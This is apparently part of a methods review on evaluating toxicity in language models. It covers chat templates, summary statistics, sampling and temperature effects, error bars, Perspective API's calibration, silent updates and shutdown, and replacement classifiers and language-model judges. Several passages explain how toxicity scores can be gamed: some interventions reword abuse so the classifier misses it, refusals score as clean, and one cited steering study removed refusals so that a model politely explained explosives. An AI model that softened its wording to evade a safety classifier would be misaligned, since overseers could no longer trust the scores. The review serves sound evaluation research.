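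The chat template's effect matters for open models because anyone who downloads one can leave the template out. If much of a chat model's politeness depends on the template's markers, a low toxicity score with the template is weak evidence of what the model writes without it.

### What goes wrong in scoring a reply

Unlike a continuation of a half-sentence, which is mostly in the author's own voice, a reply refers to someone else's words. This can make the toxicity score misleading in several new ways.

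Refusals score as nontoxic, so a model that declined every message would get a nearly perfect toxicity score but be useless to a moderator who wanted a comment classified or translated. Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. On the 20 requests for insults, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.334 and the newer GPT-4 averaged 0.478. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* attributes the difference primarily to refusals, since GPT-3.5 gave a relevant response 86% of the time and GPT-4 always did. But refusals can explain at most about 0.05 of the 0.14 gap. Even if every refusal scored zero, GPT-3.5's other responses would average 0.334 / 0.86, or about 0.39, so its insults must also have been milder than GPT-4's.

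Quoting has the opposite effect. In the same assessment, the most toxic response to a social or humanities problem answered a request to detect cyberbullying in a conversation. The answer had to mention the abusive language, which raised its score. An assistant that replied to the comment about the neighbours with "Calling them all idiots because of where they come from is unfair" could score higher for the same reason.

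Perspective API can flag a rebuttal as toxic even if it quotes nothing. Si and colleagues had three people label 950 messages and replies, and compared the majority label with the API's. The API flagged a mild retort telling someone that their behaviour made them look silly, which the majority did not consider toxic. It missed a message whose speaker claimed to know no successful Black people, which the majority did. An intervention that made a model less willing to contradict bigots could therefore improve the model's toxicity score.

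Agreement is even harder to detect. "Yes, every single one of them" contains no rude word, but as a reply to the comment about the neighbours it endorses the insult. The toxicity score can reflect this only if the classifier also sees the comment. Toxicity scores can also miss polite help with something harmful. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, weakened chat models' tendency to refuse and found more unsafe responses but no rise in toxicity scores. Their example is a courteous explanation of how to build explosives. A courteous draft of a racist leaflet would presumably also get a low toxicity score.

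Some replies contain both abuse and a refusal. In one example from *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, the model completes a half-finished insult with an obscenity and then refuses to engage with such language. A single score for the whole reply can't separate the two. Researchers can address some of these problems by having people sort a sample of replies into refusals, quotations, rebuttals, endorsements and new abuse, and by reporting the refusal rate next to the toxicity score.

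### What a report has to specify

Many papers describe the format too briefly for anyone to repeat the test. Xu and Sheng, for instance, write of RealToxicityPrompts that they "adapt its prompts to a conversational format". That could mean putting the half-sentence alone in the user's turn, adding an instruction to complete it, or asking a question about it, and these could produce very different scores.

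A usable report includes the exact template, with its markers and any instruction wrapped around the hateful text, and either the system prompt or a statement that there was none. Reporting only that default settings were used is not enough, because templates differ between models. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), the Llama and Qwen models ran with a system prompt that prohibited racist, sexist and toxic content, but the Gemma model ran without one because its template has no place for it. In a toxicity test with the same setup, Gemma might score higher only because it lacked that instruction.

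The report should also specify whose turn contains the hateful text and whose words the model should write. When the assistant's turn starts with a hateful half-sentence, the model has to continue abuse presented as its own, which is a different test from putting the same words in the user's turn.

Finally, readers need to know which words the classifier scored. Rae and colleagues cut off each reply where Gopher began to write the user's next message. Without that rule, the score would have included abuse that the model invented for the user. The choice of which words to score also matters for models that reason before answering, since their reasoning may quote the hateful prompt at length. Kini and colleagues scored only the final answer, which is what a user would normally see, although someone who runs an open model can usually read the reasoning too.

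## How do many continuations become one number?

The classifier's scores form a grid with a row for each prompt and a column for each continuation. For every unmodified model that Gehman and colleagues tested, the grid had about 100,000 rows and 25 columns. Researchers usually reduce such a grid to one of four summary statistics, which can support different conclusions about the same model.

### Four ways to summarise the scores

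Let n be the number of prompts, k the number of continuations of each prompt, and tᵢⱼ the toxicity score of continuation j of prompt i. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Mean toxicity = (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ tᵢⱼ

Toxic fraction = (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[tᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5]

Expected maximum toxicity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ tᵢⱼ

Toxicity probability = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[maxⱼ tᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5]

Mean toxicity and toxic fraction use every continuation. Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability use only the highest-scoring continuation of each prompt, so they measure the model's worst-case behavior.

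Suppose one model's five continuations of a prompt score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, while another model's five all score 0.3. The means are almost equal, at 0.32 and 0.30, but the maximums are 0.9 and 0.3. One of the first model's five continuations counts as toxic, which is enough for the prompt to count toward that model's toxicity probability. The second model scores zero on both threshold measures for this prompt.

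Saglam and Kalogerias report results for GPT-2 Large in which expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability rank two methods differently. The steering method DeStein had a lower expected maximum toxicity than their own method, TIDE (0.116 versus 0.156), but a higher toxicity probability (0.062 versus 0.003). TIDE adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt and stops as soon as the continuation scores below 0.5, so it leaves almost no continuations above that threshold but does nothing to lower scores that are already below it.

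Papers also use the term "toxicity rate" for different measures. Saglam and Kalogerias use it for the toxicity probability, while *GAPS*, a steering study by Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), uses it for the toxic fraction.

### How the number of samples changes the result

If each continuation of a prompt is toxic with chance p, independently of the others, then

Toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

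GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.48 with 25 continuations per prompt. If all the prompts were alike, each continuation would have about a 2.6% chance of being toxic. The same model would then have a toxicity probability of 0.08 with 3 continuations, 0.12 with 5, 0.23 with 10 and 0.93 with 100.

Real prompts differ in how often they draw toxic text, so nobody can reliably convert a published figure from one k to another. In the extreme case where 48% of prompts always draw toxic text and the rest never do, the toxicity probability would be 0.48 for any k, and the toxic fraction would be 48% instead of 2.6%.

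Expected maximum toxicity also rises with k. For GPT-2 without a prompt, it was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. *Aya Model* (2024), which evaluates a multilingual model, warns that both measures grow with the number of samples. Mean toxicity and toxic fraction don't change systematically with the number of samples, though extra samples make them more precise.

A large k can also hide improvements in a model that is often toxic. On toxic prompts, GPT-2's p is about 8% by the same rough estimate, and halving it would lower the toxicity probability only from 0.88 to about 0.65. Halving p from 20% to 10% would lower the toxicity probability only from 0.996 to 0.93, even though the model would produce half as many toxic continuations.

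### The 2020 baseline

Gehman and colleagues published these results for unmodified models, with 25 continuations per prompt:

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
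| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, web text | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

GPT-3 is more than a thousand times larger than the GPT-2 in this table, yet their results are nearly identical. Gehman and colleagues point out that OpenAI designed GPT-3's training data to resemble GPT-2's. CTRL's Wikipedia setting was clearly the mildest without a prompt, but was only slightly milder than the web-text setting with a prompt.

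The original table gives a standard deviation of about 0.2 next to each expected maximum. This measures the spread between prompts, not the uncertainty of the average. With 21,744 toxic prompts, the standard error of GPT-2's average of 0.75 is only about 0.19 / √21,744, or 0.001.

### Why results from different papers don't compare

Later studies changed many of the settings. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM, is a benchmark that runs many models through the same tests, with five continuations per prompt. *Whispering Experts* (2024) kept the 25 continuations but replaced Perspective API with another classifier, because the API can change without notice.

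| Study | Prompts | Continuations per prompt | Scorer | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | about 100,000 | 25 | Perspective API | expected maximum toxicity, toxicity probability |
| HELM | 1,000 | 5 | Perspective API | toxic fraction |
| *Whispering Experts* | 5,000 | 25 | another classifier | toxicity probability |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | 1,199, challenging subset | 3 | Perspective API | expected maximum toxicity |
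| Fereidouni and colleagues | 500, all toxic | 10 | RoBERTa-based classifier | toxic fraction |

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) found that HELM counted identical toxic continuations of a prompt only once but still divided by five, the total number of continuations. A model that wrote the same insult five times would therefore have a toxic fraction of 20% on that prompt instead of 100%. HELM also used the API's score for the first section of a text instead of its score for the whole text. The paper concludes that HELM's toxicity results are not comparable with those of studies that follow the 2020 procedure.

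Temperature can matter even more. At temperature T, the chance of drawing a word is proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T. Suppose the next word is either an insult, with probability 40%, or a harmless word, with probability 60%. The model writes the insult 40% of the time at temperature 1, but 1.7% of the time at 0.1, the setting Saglam and Kalogerias used. If the insult's original probability were 60% instead, it would appear 98.3% of the time at 0.1.

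Low temperature also makes the continuations of a prompt nearly identical, which brings their maximum toxicity close to the mean. Saglam and Kalogerias chose a low temperature because TIDE then needs fewer trial runs, and they argue that deployed chat models often use one. This choice also affected competing methods such as SASA, which adjusts word probabilities. SASA barely reduced toxicity in their test because one word was usually so much more probable than the rest that the adjustment didn't change which word was chosen.

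The effect of length is less clear. Gehman and colleagues limited continuations to 20 tokens, while Jain and colleagues allowed 512. *GLM-130B* (2022) scored only the first complete sentence of each continuation, because Perspective scores seemed to rise with sentence length. *Mitigating Toxic Degeneration with Empathetic Data* (2022) found that average toxicity fell as continuations got longer. Both could be true, since the continuations in the latter study were very short, and an insult makes up most of a three-word text. An intervention that changes how much a model writes can therefore change its score through length alone.

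Together, these differences can produce very different scores for the same model. Unmodified GPT-2 Large has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.591 in Saglam and Kalogerias's study and 0.385 in *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025). The 2025 paper also lists PPLM, an older method that alters activations, at 0.520, which would mean that PPLM made the model more toxic. But Gehman and colleagues had found that PPLM lowered GPT-2's toxicity considerably. The most likely explanation is that the 2025 table combines figures from different experiments or versions of the classifier.

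### What to measure alongside toxicity

A model can get a low toxicity score by writing nothing. *GLaM* (2021) gave empty continuations a score of 0 because Perspective API does not accept empty text. Gibberish usually scores low too. In *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), a language model judged the fluency of 250 outputs, and nearly everything GPT-2 wrote at steering strengths of 1.5 and above was incoherent. A fall in toxicity at those strengths is weak evidence that the model has become more civil.

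The most common check on fluency is perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means that the measuring model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among 20 tokens. Saglam and Kalogerias use a larger model from the same family to measure the perplexity of the continuations, which tests whether the new text is fluent. Fereidouni and colleagues measure the steered model's own perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, which tests whether it can still predict ordinary writing.

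A steered model's perplexity on existing text depends heavily on which text is used. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) reports that steering every layer of a Gemma model raised its perplexity on 1,000 human-written continuations by 24–26%. Earlier papers reported increases of only 1.5–7.2% on Wikipedia for similar methods. This gap may be partly because those methods are fitted to comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which resemble Wikipedia text more than they resemble the continuations.

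Repetitive text can have low perplexity because it is easy to predict, so many studies also report diversity. They often use distinct-n, which is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of n-word sequences. "So so so so so" contains four two-word sequences but only one different one, so its distinct-2 is 0.25.

Continuations can also be fluent and varied but irrelevant to the prompt. If the prompt is about new neighbours and the model continues with a soup recipe, the toxicity, perplexity and diversity scores may all be excellent. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports that steering sometimes made outputs less toxic but flatter, less coherent or less closely related to the original continuation. Its fluency judge, a language model, is given only the completion, so it can't assess whether the text fits the prompt, which requires a judge that is given both.

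General ability requires a separate test. Fereidouni and colleagues use MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and record the average probability that the model gives to the correct option. This is more sensitive than counting correct answers, which would miss an intervention that lowers the probability from 90% to 60%, because the model would still pick the right option.

### How to read a trade-off curve

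Most interventions have a strength setting. Raising it generally lowers toxicity and damages fluency, so a single result per method reveals little. A better comparison runs each method at several strengths and plots toxicity against perplexity, with better results nearer the lower left. These are some of Saglam and Kalogerias's results for GPT-2 Large:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
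|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.591 | 4.13 |
| RAD, strength 50 | 0.209 | 5.50 |
| RAD, strength 75 | 0.159 | 6.25 |
| RAD, strength 100 | 0.134 | 7.21 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 7.46 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 8.72 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 5.53 |

The three RAD rows are points on a curve of toxicity against fluency. GeDi is more toxic and less fluent than RAD at every strength, so RAD is better however much weight a reader gives to fluency. DeStein is less toxic but also less fluent than RAD at strength 100, so deciding which is better would require running RAD at higher strengths. RAD at strength 50 has almost the same perplexity as TIDE, but its toxicity is 0.05 higher. A reader who compared TIDE only with RAD at strength 100 would miss this and might prefer RAD for its lower toxicity.

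Another way to compare methods is to limit how much they can worsen the model's general performance. Fereidouni and colleagues allowed perplexity to rise by at most 5% and the MMLU measure to fall by at most 3%, then reported each method's lowest toxic fraction within those limits. For a Gemma model, this was 0.48% with their method, 3.52% with the method it extends and 6.52% without steering. They repeated the selection with 15 different limits and got an average of 0.57% for their method, so the result doesn't depend on one cut-off. However, they appear to have chosen the best steering strength on the same 500 prompts they used for the final figures, so the result probably looks slightly better than it should because of regression to the mean. Choosing the strength on separate prompts would avoid this.

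The result of comparing fluency at equal toxicity also depends on which scorer measures toxicity. In *One Vector or Many?*, a method that steers a single layer of a Granite model produced more fluent continuations than several methods that steer every layer, when toxicity was matched using one classifier. With a different scorer, none of the differences was statistically significant.

### How certain is the difference?

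Continuations of the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so ten continuations of one prompt contain less information than one continuation each of ten prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the repeated answers to each question and treating the questions as the units. For toxicity, let dᵢ be the average score of prompt i's continuations with the intervention minus the average without it, and let d̄ be the mean of these differences. Then

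Standard error = √( Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

and the 95% range is d̄ ± 1.96 standard errors.

Suppose steering lowers the toxic fraction from 20% to 17% on 500 prompts, with ten continuations per prompt from each version. Suppose also that the share of toxic continuations has a standard deviation of 0.30 between prompts for both versions, and that the two versions' shares correlate at 0.7 because the same prompts are difficult for both. The researcher could calculate the range in three ways:

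| Calculation | Estimated reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Treats all 10,000 continuations as independent | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| Uses prompt averages but ignores that both versions had the same prompts | −0.7 to 6.7 |
| Uses the difference for each prompt | 1.0 to 5.0 |

The last calculation avoids two errors. Treating the continuations as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. Ignoring the shared prompts makes it look less certain, which here would hide a real improvement.

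The mistake can be large. Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one on a reading test with several questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

If the prompts themselves come in groups, such as many requests built on one jailbreak template, the group becomes the unit of analysis. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups at random with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the range.

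Adding prompts usually improves precision more than adding continuations. Miller gives an example in which the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance, but even unlimited answers would cut it by only two-thirds, because the differences between questions remain.

Fereidouni and colleagues defend the reliability of their toxicity figures by noting that each rests on 5,000 continuations, but these come from only 500 prompts. A toxic fraction of 0.48% amounts to 24 toxic texts. Treating the continuations as independent would give about the right standard error if those texts came from 24 different prompts. If three prompts produced eight each, the correct standard error would be nearly three times as large.

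## How far can the toxicity classifier be trusted?

Every measure in the previous section depends on the classifier's scores. Adding prompts and continuations reduces sampling error, but it does not correct a classifier that consistently scores too high or too low. Most published results use scores from Perspective API, which closes on 31 December 2026, so researchers have to judge both its existing scores and its possible replacements.

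### What Perspective API returns

The API takes a piece of text and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each requested attribute, such as toxicity, insult, threat or identity attack. The numbers come from a model trained on comments that people had rated. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes how Jigsaw collected the ratings. Crowd workers read comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and other sources, without the surrounding conversation, and rated each one on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten people rated each comment, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into a single label.

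Under the API's public definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave a discussion. The raters' instructions were looser and let them call a comment toxic on either ground alone, as Hartmann and colleagues point out in their 2026 review of the API.

The model behind the API has changed over time. Gehman and colleagues used a convolutional network, a fairly simple kind of neural network, trained on comments from Wikipedia, *The New York Times* and other news sites. Its AUC was 0.97, so a randomly chosen toxic comment had a 97% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later model that reads text byte by byte, which helps it handle disguised spellings and emojis. Jigsaw trained it first on web pages and about 4.6 billion comments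 and messages, then on 38 million labelled records, heavily weighted towards English.

Hartmann and colleagues also report that the API scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. A 20-token continuation fits easily, but a 512-token one runs to roughly 2,000 characters, so its score might not reflect abuse in the last three-quarters.

### Is the score a probability?

According to Jigsaw's documentation, which a user quotes in a GitHub discussion, if "You are an idiot" scores 0.8, then eight out of ten people would find it toxic.

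Gehman and colleagues also treated the score as a probability, because Jigsaw had calibrated the model with isotonic regression. This method adjusts a classifier's scores to match how often texts at each level are toxic, while preserving the order of the scores. If the calibration holds, about 70% of texts with a score of 0.7 are toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading. Calibration holds only for the mix of texts behind it, and Jigsaw used a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Most real collections contain far less abuse. Suppose a score s is correct for an even mix, and a share π of the texts in a new collection is toxic. If toxic and non-toxic texts otherwise look the same as before, Bayes' rule gives

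P(toxic | s) = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

When π is 0.1, a score of 0.7 means a 21% chance of toxicity, and a score at the usual threshold of 0.5 means only a 10% chance.

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, found a gap of this size in real text. They took 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election, 50 from each score band of width 0.05, and five trained annotators labelled them. If the scores had been probabilities, about 500 of the tweets would have been toxic, but individual annotators labelled only between 12 and 103 as toxic. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a roughly 0.2 probability that a tweet was toxic.

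The API was much better at ranking the tweets by toxicity (an AUC of 0.90 against the annotators' majority vote) than at estimating how toxic they were. It is therefore more useful for comparing two models' toxicity than for measuring either one's. For example, a toxic fraction of 20% doesn't mean that readers would find one continuation in five toxic.

Even a perfectly calibrated probability would not measure severity. A mild playground insult should score close to 1 because almost everyone would call it rude, while a frightening but ambiguous threat might score only 0.5 because readers could disagree about it.

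The score also doesn't show how many people would object, because that depends on who is asked. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that groups historically at risk of harassment, such as LGBTQ+ people and young adults, were more likely to flag a random online comment. Jigsaw did not document who its raters were, so "eight out of ten people" refers to no known population. In Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017), Jigsaw's president describes the score more modestly, as reflecting a comment's similarity to comments that people had called toxic.

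### Agreement with human readers

Gehman and colleagues checked the API against their own judgement. Three of them labelled 100 web documents and 100 texts written by GPT-2. Their agreement with the API was 88% on the web documents and 80% on the GPT-2 texts, and the correlation between their judgements and the API's scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. With samples this small, the drop in agreement could be due to chance, but the drop in correlation probably isn't. GPT-2 often wrote half-coherent text, which may be harder for people to judge too. Neither sample included text from a detoxified model, although this research mainly uses the API to compare such text with the original.

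Perspective can also be less accurate on text from newer models. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 7,838 texts about 34 identity groups from six language models, often using jailbreak prompts, and labelled each text by hand as hateful or not. It measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are hateful with the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags. Perspective's F1 was 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 but 0.621 on text from GPT-4.

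One reason was profanity, which GPT-4 used in 53% of its non-hateful texts, often for emphasis, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. The API classified only 46% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts correctly. An intervention that only stopped such a model from swearing would improve its score even if the model wrote as much hate as before.

### The same text, scored again

Jigsaw numbered some releases of the model, but it kept no public changelog, did not announce every update and gave users no way to stay on an older version. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by sending old text back to the API. In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores date from before September 2020:

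| | Published scores | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average toxicity of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | 25,000 | 5,228 |
| Full sentences scoring below 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |

The classifier scored the same prompt text twice. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way. The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, though its counts imply 46%.

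The changes also affected comparisons between models. The HELM benchmark had been active for only about six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its outputs in April 2023. The toxic fraction changed for 13 of its 37 models, and the ranking changed in 24 places. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd because its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. Many models had nearly equal scores, so small changes reordered them.

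The most worrying result for research on interventions concerns UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier. Its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% with no change in its text. That 9.6-point drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst of four results in the trade-off table above (DeStein, TIDE, and RAD at strengths 50 and 75).

The UDDIA paper also took its competitors' results from a 2021 study, so its comparison combined scores from different dates. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods together, UDDIA looked worse against its competitors than in the published results.

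Rescoring only the continuations also makes a model look safer, because the old labels keep thousands of prompts in the toxic group that the newer API scores as non-toxic. These milder prompts lead to less toxic continuations. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too, measured toxicity on toxic prompts rose again, because only the harsher prompts remained in that group.

### Errors that change with the intervention

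A classifier doesn't have to be perfect to compare two versions of a model. Let π be the share of continuations that are truly toxic, a the share of those that the classifier flags, and b the share of non-toxic continuations that it wrongly flags. Then

Measured toxic fraction = aπ + b(1 − π)

If a and b are the same for both versions, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by (a − b). Classifier errors then make a real improvement look smaller, but they can't create one. An intervention that changes the kind of text the model writes may also change a and b, in which case this no longer holds.

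In the following invented example, b is always 5%:

| Version of the model | Truly toxic | Share of toxic text flagged | Measured toxic fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Intervention that halves toxicity | 10% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Intervention that only softens the wording | 20% | 40% | 12% |

The useless intervention gets a slightly better result than the useful one, and no amount of extra sampling would reveal the mistake.

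Hartmann and colleagues describe several errors that could shift in this way. The API gives the same words the same score regardless of who wrote them or what came before. It misjudges quotations, rebuttals and veiled hate, and it flags reclaimed slurs that members of a group use among themselves. In one study the review cites, the API's F1 for detecting political incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

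Identity words can also cause the classifier to score harmless text as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that most comments in the training data that mentioned a race, religion or gender were toxic, and that the raters had labelled them correctly. The model therefore learned to treat identity words as signs of toxicity. In Jigsaw slides published by Data Council, a model trained without correction gave a toxicity score of 0.82 to a sentence announcing the opening of a gay and lesbian film festival.

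Jigsaw reduced this bias by adding non-toxic text from Wikipedia articles that contained such words. Rieder and Skop note that the correction worked well for the identity terms it covered, which came from Jigsaw's hand-compiled list of 51. The correction is less certain to work for terms not on the list.

The API also overrates the toxicity of African American English, and its scores vary between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the equivalent English insult scored 0.97. Jigsaw documented too little of the rating process for outsiders to tell whether such gaps come from the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments. If steering makes a model stop naming minorities, that alone may lower its measured toxicity.

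### One tool that labels, filters and grades

Of the 241 papers in the review, 61 used Perspective API to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data. Others used its scores as labels to train classifiers or detoxification methods, and sometimes then used the same API to evaluate the result.

Using the same classifier to filter training data and grade the model's output compounds the classifier's errors, much as using it to select prompts and grade continuations does. Filtering a training corpus with the API removes harmless dialect text that it misclassifies as toxic, but keeps politely worded contempt. A model trained on the remaining text will write little in the dialect and will produce some polite contempt, and the API will still give its output low toxicity scores.

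The same problem can arise with an intervention. A method guided by the API's scores will favour any change that lowers them, whether it makes the text civil or rewords the abuse so that the API fails to detect it, as in the last row of the invented example. A good result on a classifier is therefore weaker evidence of reduced toxicity the more closely the method follows that classifier.

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this circularity is qualitative, so its effect on published results is unknown. They also note that Jigsaw published unusually detailed information about the API, including Jigsaw's own tests for bias, which made the API's faults easier to find than those of closed competitors. In tests on real posts, the API still did better than academic hate speech models, though all of them did badly.

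### What the closure takes away

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped accepting new users in February and is not helping existing ones move to another tool. It says it is ending the service because demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

After that date, nobody will be able to score a new continuation with Perspective or check an old score, so a method developed in 2027 can't be added to a table of Perspective results. Researchers can still compare it with older methods by scoring all the outputs with another classifier, but only if the earlier researchers published their continuations or someone generates them again.

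Hartmann and colleagues have released an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. It contains record identifiers and scores, but researchers have to obtain the texts from the original datasets. Researchers can use the archive to test how closely a new classifier reproduces the old scores on the same text. Hartmann and colleagues recommend it only for these historical comparisons, because a successor that reproduced the scores perfectly would also reproduce their errors.

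### Replacement classifiers

Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. Researchers can download it and keep using the same version, which avoids silent updates. But its developers trained it on comments from three Jigsaw competitions, so it shares much of Perspective's definition of toxicity. They warn that it scores swearing as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.

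*Breaking Bad Tokens* used Detoxify for its main results and checked one steering setup with Perspective. The two classifiers ranked the outputs almost identically, so the result didn't depend on a quirk of Detoxify. But the classifiers learned from similar ratings, so their agreement is weak evidence that the steered text was less abusive.

Researchers can also choose among classifiers made by training RoBERTa, a general language model from 2019, on labelled examples. In the test by Shen and colleagues, a RoBERTa model trained on tweets, TweetHate, had an F1 of 0.864, and one trained on the hate speech dataset DynaHate had 0.825, compared with 0.821 for Perspective. The weights of both models are public too, but they are trained to detect hate speech. A study that switches from Perspective to one of them therefore measures hate speech instead of toxicity, and should miss insults that have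 nothing to do with a person's identity.

Thresholds also differ from one classifier to another. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, ran two classifiers on the same 1.25 million news comments, each at its usual setting. Detoxify flagged 3.8% of the comments and IMSYPP flagged 37.3%. Human raters had called 7.6% toxic. A toxic fraction therefore means little unless the reader knows both the classifier and its threshold.

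OpenAI's moderation service is free, but it has the same main weakness as Perspective. OpenAI can replace the model at any time without changing the service's name, so two researchers who use the service may get scores from different models under the same name.

Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open language models trained to check text against a written policy. A researcher could address some of Perspective's worst gaps by writing a policy that covers polite contempt and exempts quotation, and by including the hateful prompt as context for the continuation. However, changing the policy's wording can alter the results, just as a new model version can. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed version and a clear definition of what it measures and where that measurement stops being valid.

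### Language models as judges

Researchers can also give a general-purpose language model a definition of toxicity and ask it to label each text. They can ask it about severity too, which they can't do with Perspective. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) used this method to rate posts on X from 1 to 5. It used a small Gemma model because GPT-4.1-nano, though it performed better, cost nearly ten times as much.

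How well judges perform depends heavily on the test. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), GPT-4o-mini correctly classified 98.7% of the English sentences in HateCheck. HateCheck consists of short sentences written to test hate speech classifiers, and most leave little doubt about the right answer.

Model-written text is harder to classify. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to relabel the HateBench texts, and it matched the human labels on 86.4% of them. It labeled 748 non-hateful texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as non-hateful. Its F1 for hate ranged from 0.754 on texts about Asian people to 0.959 on texts about Christians. Overall, it did about as well as TweetHate, a far smaller model.

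Percentage agreement can be misleading when toxic texts are rare. If two people each flagged 7.6% of comments at random, they would still agree on 86% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.72 between GPT-5.4-mini and human labels, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model had received a full definition of toxicity and rules for borderline cases. It scored highest of several detectors tested on the same sample, so 0.72 may slightly overstate how well it agrees with human labels.

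Yue's study, from October 2026, found much lower agreement. It compared seven language models' labels with crowd labels on Civil Comments, an archive of comments from news sites. In a 5% sample, the models' agreement with the crowd (kappa) ranged from 0.21 to 0.33 when each model flagged as many comments as the crowd did. Using their own thresholds for toxicity, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% of comments and Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27%.

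Much of the over-flagging came from the word "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". The pattern also appeared in comments where no rater had found anything wrong, so subtle rudeness that the crowd missed is unlikely to explain it.

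Replies deeper in a thread contain "you" more often. As a result, Haiku's labels show toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels show it falling by 0.12. Yue also showed the models the comment being replied to, which ought to make it clear that "you" is often just part of answering someone. But among replies, this widened the gap between Haiku's trend and the crowd's from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic also made the false trend steeper. Giving it eight labelled examples raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but made the trend worse, so a judge that agrees better with people overall can still be worse for a particular comparison.

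When given the parent comment, both models also caught a smaller share of toxic replies if that comment was itself toxic, which matters for tests with hateful prompts. Haiku caught 69% of toxic replies to toxic comments and 73% of toxic replies to civil ones, while the open model Qwen2.5-7B caught 17% and 27%. These models apparently rate abuse as milder when it follows other abuse. A judge needs the prompt to recognise that "Yes, every single one of them" endorses an insult, but including the prompt may also make it more lenient towards open abuse. A researcher could run the judge with and without the prompt and have people read the continuations whose labels differ.

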